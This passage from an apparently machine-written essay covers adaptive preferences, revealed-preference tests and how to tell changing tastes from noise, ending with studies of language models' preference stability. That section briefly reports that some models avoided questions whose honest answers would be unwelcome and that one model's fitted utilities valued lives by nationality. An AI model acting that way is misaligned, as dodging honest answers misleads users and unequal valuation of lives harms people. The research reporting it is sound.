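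Elster thinks this recommendation is unacceptable because the old contentment depended on people not wanting what they couldn't have, and losing that contentment made them more autonomous. He doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He admits, however, that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes rather than new wants, and that a utilitarian could reasonably set that part aside.

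Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, shows that the difficulty remains even if we take account of people's meta-preferences. Paul is a struggling artist who would hate to become a banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 to 1, he gives that life 0.3 and his present one 0.8. If he became a successful banker, he would give the banker's life a 1. As with Aneri's choice of career, neither self's score is clearly the right one to use. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare instead by a list of goods that people with many different values can recognise. By that measure, the person who dropped five wants would have gained nothing.

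### When it pays to adapt

These objections don't show that an agent would do better with preferences that ignored its situation. Preferences that move away from what is available can be far worse. Elster describes someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London, and such a person would pay to move every time.

Elster also gives an example, based on work by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, of a person who always wants more of whatever they have least of. Suppose this person starts with half a loaf of bread and one and a half bottles of wine. They accept each of these exchanges as an improvement:

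| | Loaves | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| After one exchange | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| After two | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| After three | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Someone whose preferences between two goods change can take a series of steps, each an improvement by their preferences at the time, and end up with less of both goods than they started with. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that adaptive preferences, which roughly lean towards what a person already has, protect against this. If preferences are adaptive and meet some technical conditions, no such series of improvements leads back to its starting point.

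A further theorem shows that a single fixed function V can then describe all the improvements. V(y) is greater than V(x) when the person can get from x to y by a series of steps they welcome. Preferences can therefore change constantly while the changes have a consistent direction. This consistency does not show whether people are right to be content, because someone who has adapted to poverty may refuse every step away from it and so never move in a cycle.

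Adapting preferences can also make up for mistaken beliefs. In 1984, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod simulated an agent in an environment too complex for it to understand correctly. For many settings of the simulation, an agent that revised its utility function after surprising results did better than one that kept its function fixed.

Suppose a farmer believes that a unit of stored water adds half a tonne to future harvests, when it really adds two. After a year of saving water, the harvest is much better than expected. The farmer doesn't work out why, but comes to like saving water for its own sake, as if each unit brought a further 1.5 tonnes. The farmer now makes the same choices as someone with correct beliefs and has better harvests. But the new liking is useful only as long as the error lasts. If an agronomist later corrects the belief, the farmer will value a unit at 3.5 tonnes and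 save too much.

Animals often respond to a reward according to what they are used to. An animal that has had plenty of food may work less hard for a small reward than one that has never had much. This contrast effect can look like a failure to value food consistently. In 2013, John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston showed that it can be part of the best policy for an animal in a changing environment. The animal doesn't know how conditions will develop, so past conditions help it decide whether to make an effort now or wait.

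Suppose a bird has to forage on one of the next two days and doesn't want to go out on both, because each trip exposes it to hawks. Today it could find 5 units of food. Tomorrow it will find 10 if conditions are good and 2 if they are bad. A bird that has mostly known good conditions puts the chance of a good day at 75%, expects 8 units tomorrow and waits. A bird that has mostly known bad conditions puts the chance at 25%, expects 4 units and goes out today. Although the two birds appear to value food differently, both want as much as possible, and they respond differently to the same 5 units because they have different beliefs about tomorrow.

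Adaptation can also help a brain make accurate comparisons. Aldo Rustichini and colleagues (2017) studied cells in monkeys' brains that respond to the value of an offer, such as a quantity of juice. These cells adapt to the range of values on offer. Rustichini and colleagues showed that, for cells whose firing rises in a straight line with value, this adaptation gives the animal the highest expected payoff.

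Suppose a cell can fire up to 20 times a second. If offers range from 0 to 10 drops of juice, each extra drop can add 2 to the firing rate. If they range only from 0 to 2 drops, a cell that adapts can add 10 for each drop. Random variation of 3 or 4 in the rate would often hide a one-drop difference in the first case, but not in the second. But a rate of 20 then means 10 drops in the first case and 2 in the second, so anything that uses the signal also needs information about the range.

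### Values carried into a new setting

People seem to lose track of the setting when they learn values by trial and error. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* concludes that adjusting values to the range of outcomes improves learning "at the cost of irrational preferences". Later experiments have used a design that shows these two effects separately.

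Participants first learn about pairs of options without being told what the options are worth. Suppose the options in a rich pair are worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average, and those in a poor pair are worth 0.75 and 0.25. The difference is 5 points in the rich pair and half a point in the poor one. In a later phase, the experimenters mix the pairs, so participants have to choose between the worse option from the rich pair and the better option from the poor one. They should choose the option from the rich pair, which is worth 1.75 points more.

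A person who learned the values in points should find the rich pair much easier. But someone who rescales each pair from 0 to 1 will find them equally easy, because the better option is worth 1 and the worse option 0 in both. If that person then has to choose between the worse option from the rich pair and the better option from the poor pair, they will compare a 0 with a 1 and choose the option worth fewer points.

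In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, 561 people from several countries did a task with these differences in value. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most participants in psychology experiments.) They chose the better option about 80% of the time whether the difference was 5 points or half a point, as rescaling predicts. In the mixed phase, the sign of rescaling is that people choose correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

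Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) found such errors in a large sample and varied how hard the learning task was. People made more of these errors when learning was easier, which would be surprising if the errors came from confusion or poor learning. A possible explanation is that people who learn a setting well also adapt to it more completely, and so have more adaptation to undo when they leave it.

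Researchers have tried to identify the rule people use to adjust an option's value to the alternatives. Range normalisation values an option by where it lies between the worst and best available, while divisive normalisation divides its value by the total value of all the options. Suppose the options are worth 10 and 20, and someone adds another worth 15. The best option's value stays at 1 under range normalisation but falls from 20/30, or 0.67, to 20/45, or 0.44, under divisive normalisation. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* varied both the number of options and their range, and the results favoured range normalisation.

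However, people may not be rescaling values. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people keep track of an option's absolute value but add a fixed internal reward for having picked the best option available. If that reward is worth 3 points, the better option in the poor pair gets 3.75, which beats the 2.5 of the worse option in the rich pair. If it is worth only 1 point, the total is 1.75 and the person chooses correctly. On this explanation, the person has a second aim besides points, rather than a new scale for measuring them. Choosing the 0.75 option in the mixed pair is a mistake even for someone who values success, because it is no longer the best option there.

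People retain some information about absolute value. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, participants learned about two options with equal average rewards, each paired with a different alternative. When they first had to choose between the two, about 65% preferred the same one, and the preference depended on how far each option had been in value from its original alternative. This happened whether participants had seen the results of both options in a pair or only of the one they chose. Across all four times participants faced this choice, the preference was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied more on absolute values once they encountered options they had never compared.

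Whether adapting is a good policy therefore depends partly on how often a person has to compare options from different settings. Suppose rescaling raises their accuracy in the poor pair from 60% to 80%. The options differ by half a point, so they gain 0.1 points per choice on average. Suppose it also makes them choose wrongly whenever the pairs are mixed, losing 1.75 points each time. Rescaling then gains more points than it loses if they face the poor pair more than 17.5 times for every mixed choice. A person who rarely leaves familiar settings does well to adapt, although when they do leave, their choices will conflict with their own preference for more points.

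An agent could avoid most of this loss by remembering the scale along with the value. Suppose one option scored 0, the bottom of a range from 2.5 to 7.5 points, and another scored 1, the top of a range from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent that remembers both ranges can convert the scores back to 2.5 and 0.75 points and choose the first option. That takes more memory, and the agent has to notice that the setting has changed.

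## Testing a change from choices

An agent that moves to a new setting may keep its old preferences, revise them or just choose more carelessly, and an observer often sees only its choices. Economists have an exact test for whether a single stable preference ranking could explain a set of purchases. Showing that the ranking changed is harder, because mistakes could produce the same purchases.

### When no stable ranking fits

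Suppose a farmer spends $10 a year on sacks of grain and tanks of water:

| | Price of grain | Price of water | Farmer buys | Cost of the other year's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $1 | $2 | 2 sacks, 4 tanks | $8 |
| Second year | $2 | $1 | 4 sacks, 2 tanks | $8 |

In the first year, the farmer bought 2 sacks and 4 tanks, but could have bought 4 sacks and 2 tanks and had $2 left for more of either. A farmer who always wants more grain and more water must therefore have preferred 2 sacks and 4 tanks. In the second year, the farmer could have bought 2 sacks and 4 tanks with $2 to spare, but bought 4 sacks and 2 tanks. No stable utility function that increases with grain and water fits both purchases. The function has to be increasing because someone who is indifferent between everything could buy anything, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference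 and revealed preference cycles*.

A buyer who chooses one bundle when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first, and the preference is strict if the other costs less. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if a chain of these preferences leads from A to B, the buyer cannot also have revealed a strict preference for B over A. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits them.

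To apply the theorem, we look for a utility level u for each purchase and a positive number λ, which represents the value of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

For the farmer, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each purchase would have to be worth less than the other, so no such numbers exist. With a longer record, a computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist.

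Real buyers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how badly a record fails. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a common measure, Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. It counts a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the rejected bundle cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. The farmer spent $10 and rejected bundles that cost $8, so the index is 0.8. A stable utility function could explain both purchases if we allowed the farmer to waste up to 20% of the budget.

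Passing the test may mean little if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by how often random choices would fail it. A farmer who spent a random share of the $10 on grain each year would contradict themselves only one time in nine. If they had only $4 in the first year, they could never contradict themselves, because they could not have afforded the second year's $10 purchase in the first year. Rising incomes weaken tests on real purchases in the same way.

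### How many changes to allow

We can easily explain the farmer's purchases with a different utility function for each year. In the first year, the function could be 0.2 ln(grain) + 0.8 ln(water), and in the second year 0.8 ln(grain) + 0.2 ln(water). A buyer with the first function spends $2 on grain and $8 on water, and a buyer with the second does the reverse. But we could explain any two purchases by saying that the farmer's tastes had changed. Ferreira and Gravel (2017) observe in *Choice with Time* that a theory that allows preferences to change in every period fits any behaviour.

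Ferreira and Gravel make the idea testable by recording when each choice happened and limiting the number of changes. Suppose a farmer chooses between heavy and sparing irrigation every year for six years and is never indifferent. Three years of heavy irrigation followed by three of sparing irrigation fit a single change of preference. Alternating every year would require five changes. If the farmer tossed a coin each year, 12 of the 64 possible sequences, or 19%, would show at most one change. Over twelve years, the share falls to 0.6%, so a single switch in a long record is good evidence against chance.

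The dates can also reveal patterns that look like changing preferences but aren't. Ferreira and Gravel describe someone who tries each option before forming a preference, so their early choices may be inconsistent but their later ones shouldn't be. They also describe someone who often repeats their last choice out of inertia. A farmer like this might keep irrigating sparingly after a drought without having come to prefer it.

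### What people expect to want

People sometimes reveal that they expect their preferences to change by what they would pay to add or remove options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, base a test on choices between menus, which are sets of options for a later date. A farmer could choose on Monday whether Tuesday's menu will contain a grain voucher, a water voucher or both. The dollar values of the menus might be:

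| Menu for Tuesday | Expects stable tastes | Waiting for a forecast | Expects to want water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Water only | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Grain and water | 5 | 6 | 2 |

As in the voucher trades, the farmer waiting for a forecast is glad to have the extra option, which has a one in four chance of being worth $4 more than grain. The farmer who expects to want water would pay up to $3 to have that option removed.

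Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom requires that, when two menus are combined, the agent is indifferent between the combined menu and at least one of the originals. The farmer who expects stable tastes and the farmer who expects to want water both satisfy it. The farmer waiting for a forecast violates it by valuing the combined menu more than either original. Someone who could resist the water voucher only with effort might value the combined menu at $4, which would also violate the axiom. Together with other conditions, the axiom identifies consistent planning, the approach of the sophisticated agent.

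Monday's choices show only what the farmer expects. A farmer whose tastes will change without warning makes the same choices on Monday as one whose tastes won't change. To find out whether the expectation was correct, an observer must also see what the farmer does on Tuesday. If it was, removing an option the farmer wouldn't have chosen should not change how much the farmer values the menu on Monday. A farmer who pays to have water removed, but picks grain on other Tuesdays when both are available, has predicted their own behaviour badly.

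Even a full record of someone's choices can have more than one explanation. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a person who removes an option may have the same preferences throughout but find the option too tempting to resist. They also show that a model of costly self-control can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits consistent planning. Willingness to pay for fewer options is therefore good evidence that a person expects a conflict, but it doesn't show that their tastes will change.

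### Changes that leave no trace in purchases

Purchases can also pass Afriat's test when tastes have changed. Selden and Wei call a plan effectively consistent if naive and sophisticated agents would both carry it out and some unchanging utility function would produce it.

Suppose someone has $12 for three days' food, which costs $1 a unit on every day. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the amounts they eat. One of Selden and Wei's examples gives this person the following utility functions:

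First day: (c₁c₂)^¼ + (c₁c₃)^½

Second day: −1/c₂ − 1/c₃

On the first day, the person eats 6 units and plans to eat ⅔ of a unit on the second day and 5⅓ units on the third. On the second day, they want to divide the remaining food equally, so they eat 3 units on each of the last two days. An observer who sees only 6, 3 and 3 could explain these choices with a single utility function, c₁c₂c₃/(c₂ + c₃). This function correctly predicts what the person would buy at any prices, so further purchases would not reveal the change.

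Selden and Wei give two conditions under which this happens. In one, first-day consumption multiplies later consumption in the same way in both utility functions, perhaps after some transformation. The amount the person eats on the first day then doesn't depend on later food prices or on how they will divide what is left. In the other, the utility functions are quasilinear, meaning that one good adds to utility at a constant rate. When either condition holds, the observer has to look beyond purchases. The person in the example would reveal the change by stating a plan and breaking it, or by paying on the first day to make five and a third units unavailable until the third day.

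### How much tobacco tastes had to change

If tastes may change for only one good, we can ask how large the change must have been. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, add a term to a stable utility function v:

uₜ = v(all goods) + αₜ × (quantity of the changing good)

Only the number αₜ in the function changes over time. Dividing αₜ by the value of an extra dollar, λₜ, gives the change in what the person would pay for one more unit. A fall in taste has the same effect as a higher price, so Adams and colleagues describe the change using the "virtual price" at which someone with the original tastes would have made the same purchase.

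If the farmer with $10 a year changed only their taste for water, they must have acted in the second year as if water cost more than $2 a tank, although it really cost $1. At a virtual price of $3, for example, their purchase would have cost $14 and the bundle they turned down $16, so there would be no contradiction. A change in taste for grain, with the farmer acting as if grain cost less than $1 a sack, would explain the purchases equally well, so we can't tell from the two purchases which taste changed.

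Adams and colleagues prove that, even if tastes can change for just one good, the theory can explain any finite record of choices in which the quantity of that good is different every time. They therefore use the theory to estimate the smallest change in taste that would explain a record, not to test whether tastes changed at all.

Adams and colleagues applied this test to British spending on tobacco between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became more expensive relative to other everyday goods. They used household surveys from every second year, partly to reduce the effect of habit. The surveys did not follow the same people, so they tracked the generation aged 25 to 35 in 1980. They divided it into two education groups, and each of those into light, moderate and heavy smokers. This assumes that people in each education group kept the same rank in tobacco spending. To make the test more powerful,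 they estimated what each group would buy if it had just enough money, at the new prices, to buy what it had bought before.

Prices alone could not explain the behaviour of any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated group's taste moved further away from tobacco. Among heavy smokers, the difference between the education groups was not statistically significant, and the taste of the less educated group hardly changed in some years.

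This is strong evidence that something other than prices and incomes affected people's choices, but it may not have been a change in their fundamental preferences. Adams and colleagues report that people became much more likely to know that smoking causes heart disease. By 1996, 83.3% of the more educated group knew this, compared with 72.4% of the less educated. A smoker who had always wanted to stay healthy and then learned about the risk would also act as if tobacco had become more expensive.

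### Repeated moral judgements

Someone may answer the same question differently because of a lapse of attention. Asking again soon afterwards helps measure how often this happens. Suppose someone prefers one option but picks the other 10% of the time by mistake. Two of their answers will differ 18% of the time, whether they answer on the same day or a week apart. If their preference reverses during the week, answers from the same day will still differ 18% of the time, but answers from before and after the reversal will differ 82% of the time.

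In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Sessions were up to three days apart, and the study lasted up to two weeks. Of the 1,410 participants, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

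People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice was harder for them, when they considered more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But random errors would also cause more changes in hard choices, because a small error can reverse a close judgement.

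Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared what the models predicted for new pairs of patients. If two models agreed on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their stability would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Splitting people at the median on each measure gave four groups:

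| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers relied on fewer features over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or had become tired. People with unstable answers but stable models kept using many features in much the same way. Those who were unstable on both measures greatly changed how much weight they gave each feature, and they answered faster than the people whose models were stable. Models trained on an individual's earlier answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher when predicting this group's choices than when predicting those of people who were stable on both measures.

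The people with stable models and unstable answers are the best candidates for having a fixed preference and answering noisily. The people whose models and answers were both unstable are harder to interpret, because someone with fixed values who answers carelessly would also produce a different model in each session. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights. A median split also puts about half of the participants on the unstable side however stable people are, so the group sizes don't show how common real change is. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to show why an individual changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

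Kanwal and Tran point out in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that asking people about their preferences can itself change those preferences. A person who simplifies their view of kidney allocation over 300 comparisons might not have done so if nobody had asked.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Researchers can put the same question to a language model thousands of times without tiring it, which makes noise much easier to measure. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function with random variation. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

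Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options produced cyclic preferences, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted functions also implied exchange rates, some of them disturbing. In GPT-4o's, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

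These questions were hypothetical, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to start on whatever task they chose. The study also found fewer cycles in more capable models. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of new choices by seven models, but the paper reports a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour.

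Researchers have also given language models budgets to spend. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a 2023 study found that GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997, higher than people in similar experiments. But that study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and a later one found that a model satisfied GARP much less often when told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that such tests treat a prompt as a budget and generated text as a purchase, which the original theory was not meant to cover.

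All these results concern coherence in one setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models chose between outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of 50 outcomes was very similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, so a model that traded them at 10:1 in one task might trade them at about 25:1 in another.

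Trhlik and colleagues also asked models to compare countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. For one model, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words. The task therefore affects the model's choices, but its preferences may not differ between tasks. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks the post should say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

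Some of these shifts could be sensible. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, distinguish stability, meaning the same answer when only irrelevant details change, from consistency across larger differences, such as who benefits. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain, and found the certain amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble.

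Changing the order, wording or format of the offers barely affected this amount for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw the offers together or separately. That difference is hard to justify, because the offers were the same.

Five of the nine models tested were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, and Kimi K3 switched to the certain option 1.8 tokens earlier. The extra caution is reasonable for a model that expects people to dislike risk. GPT-5.6 Sol made no such distinction. It was neutral about risk when the average payoff was $10, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty when that payoff was $10 million. Its stable answers about tokens did not show how it would treat large sums of money.

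Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they increasingly calculate the average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. Older models were closer to neutral about risk when they saw all the offers together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Models could also be stable without maximising the average. In stories where a bad result would close a bridge or cause a bank to fail, they were cautious whatever the wording. They were less stable in stories that left the consequences of a low result unstated. Stable answers may therefore show that a model has found a clear rule for one kind of problem, without showing much about what it would do where that rule doesn't apply.

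Other studies have found a similar mixture of consistent and inconsistent choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices between risky investments rarely formed cycles, but also depended on the labels and positions of the options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models read a description of someone's preferences and judged offers of flights, apartments and hotels. No single stable set of dollar values could explain their answers, particularly across different types of question.

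A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while it answers these questions, so the experiments show how one fixed system responds to different prompts, much as someone with a fixed utility function carries an umbrella only in rain. Training can produce a more lasting change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had acquired different preferences in an earlier stage of training but ended with similar ones. The earlier preferences largely determined how easily later prompts could reverse the models' answers. Models that make the same choices now can therefore differ in how stable those choices are, like the two medical students with different levels of commitment.

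### A procedure for testing a change

No single one of these methods can separate a stable utility function, a change in preferences and noise. The following procedure combines them:

1. **Fix the descriptions and predictions.** Before seeing any choices, write down which outcomes count as different and what each explanation predicts. Decide how many changes of preference to allow.
2. **Measure the trade-offs.** Offer trades at many rates, and repeat some offers within the same period to measure noise. Choose offers that someone answering at random would probably fail.
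3. **Change one relevant feature.** Keep everything else the same, and separately measure beliefs, skills and habits that might also change.
4. **Change an irrelevant feature as a control.** Reorder or reword the offers for a similar agent, or for the same agent at another time.
5. **Restore the original situation.** Measure the trade-offs again, more than once if the effect may fade.
6. **Check each period separately.** Look for contradictions within each period before comparing periods.
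7. **Predict new choices.** Use offers that played no part in fitting the explanation.

For example, suppose a farmer starts with 100 tonnes of crop and 100 megalitres of water, and the observer expects utility to be ln(crop) + ln(water). A drought then halves the water. If the farmer's tastes change during the drought so that water gets 1.5 times its original weight, the function becomes ln(crop) + 1.5 ln(water). The procedure could produce these exchange rates, in tonnes for a very small amount of water, expressed per megalitre:

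| Situation | Stable utility | Orderly change | Mostly noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 megalitres | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Offers reworded | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Drought, 50 megalitres | 2 | 3 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Original restored | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| New test, 80 megalitres | 1.25 | 1.88 | 0.5 to 3 |

The results suggest a stable utility if the rate moves by the predicted amount and goes back when the water returns, and if the same utility correctly predicts the new test. They suggest an orderly change if the farmer's choices are consistent within each period but conflict between the periods before and after the drought, and if the new weight predicts later choices. The rate could also stay at 1.5 because the farmer has become more skilled with water or expects more droughts, so the observer must rule these out before calling the result a change of taste.

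If the rates vary as much within each period as between periods, the difference is probably noise. Suppose repeated measurements in one period typically differ from their average by 0.3. The average of nine independent measurements then has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14. A lasting rise from 1 to 1.5 would be more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. But if rewording the offers also raises the rate to 1.5, the drought may have had no special effect. The farmer's choices would then depend on how the offers are presented, a systematic fault that averaging can't remove.

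If the farmer's preferences change several times, the observer can also test whether one meta-preference explains the whole sequence. If the rate is the farmer's estimate of something and the observer knows how uncertain the farmer is, the movement test can show whether the changes look like learning.

With a language model, the observer can give each situation to a fresh copy, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. But this makes step 5 trivial, because a fresh copy given the original prompt has never experienced the change. To find out whether an experience has a lasting effect, the observer has to restore the original situation within the same conversation, or test the model before and after further training.
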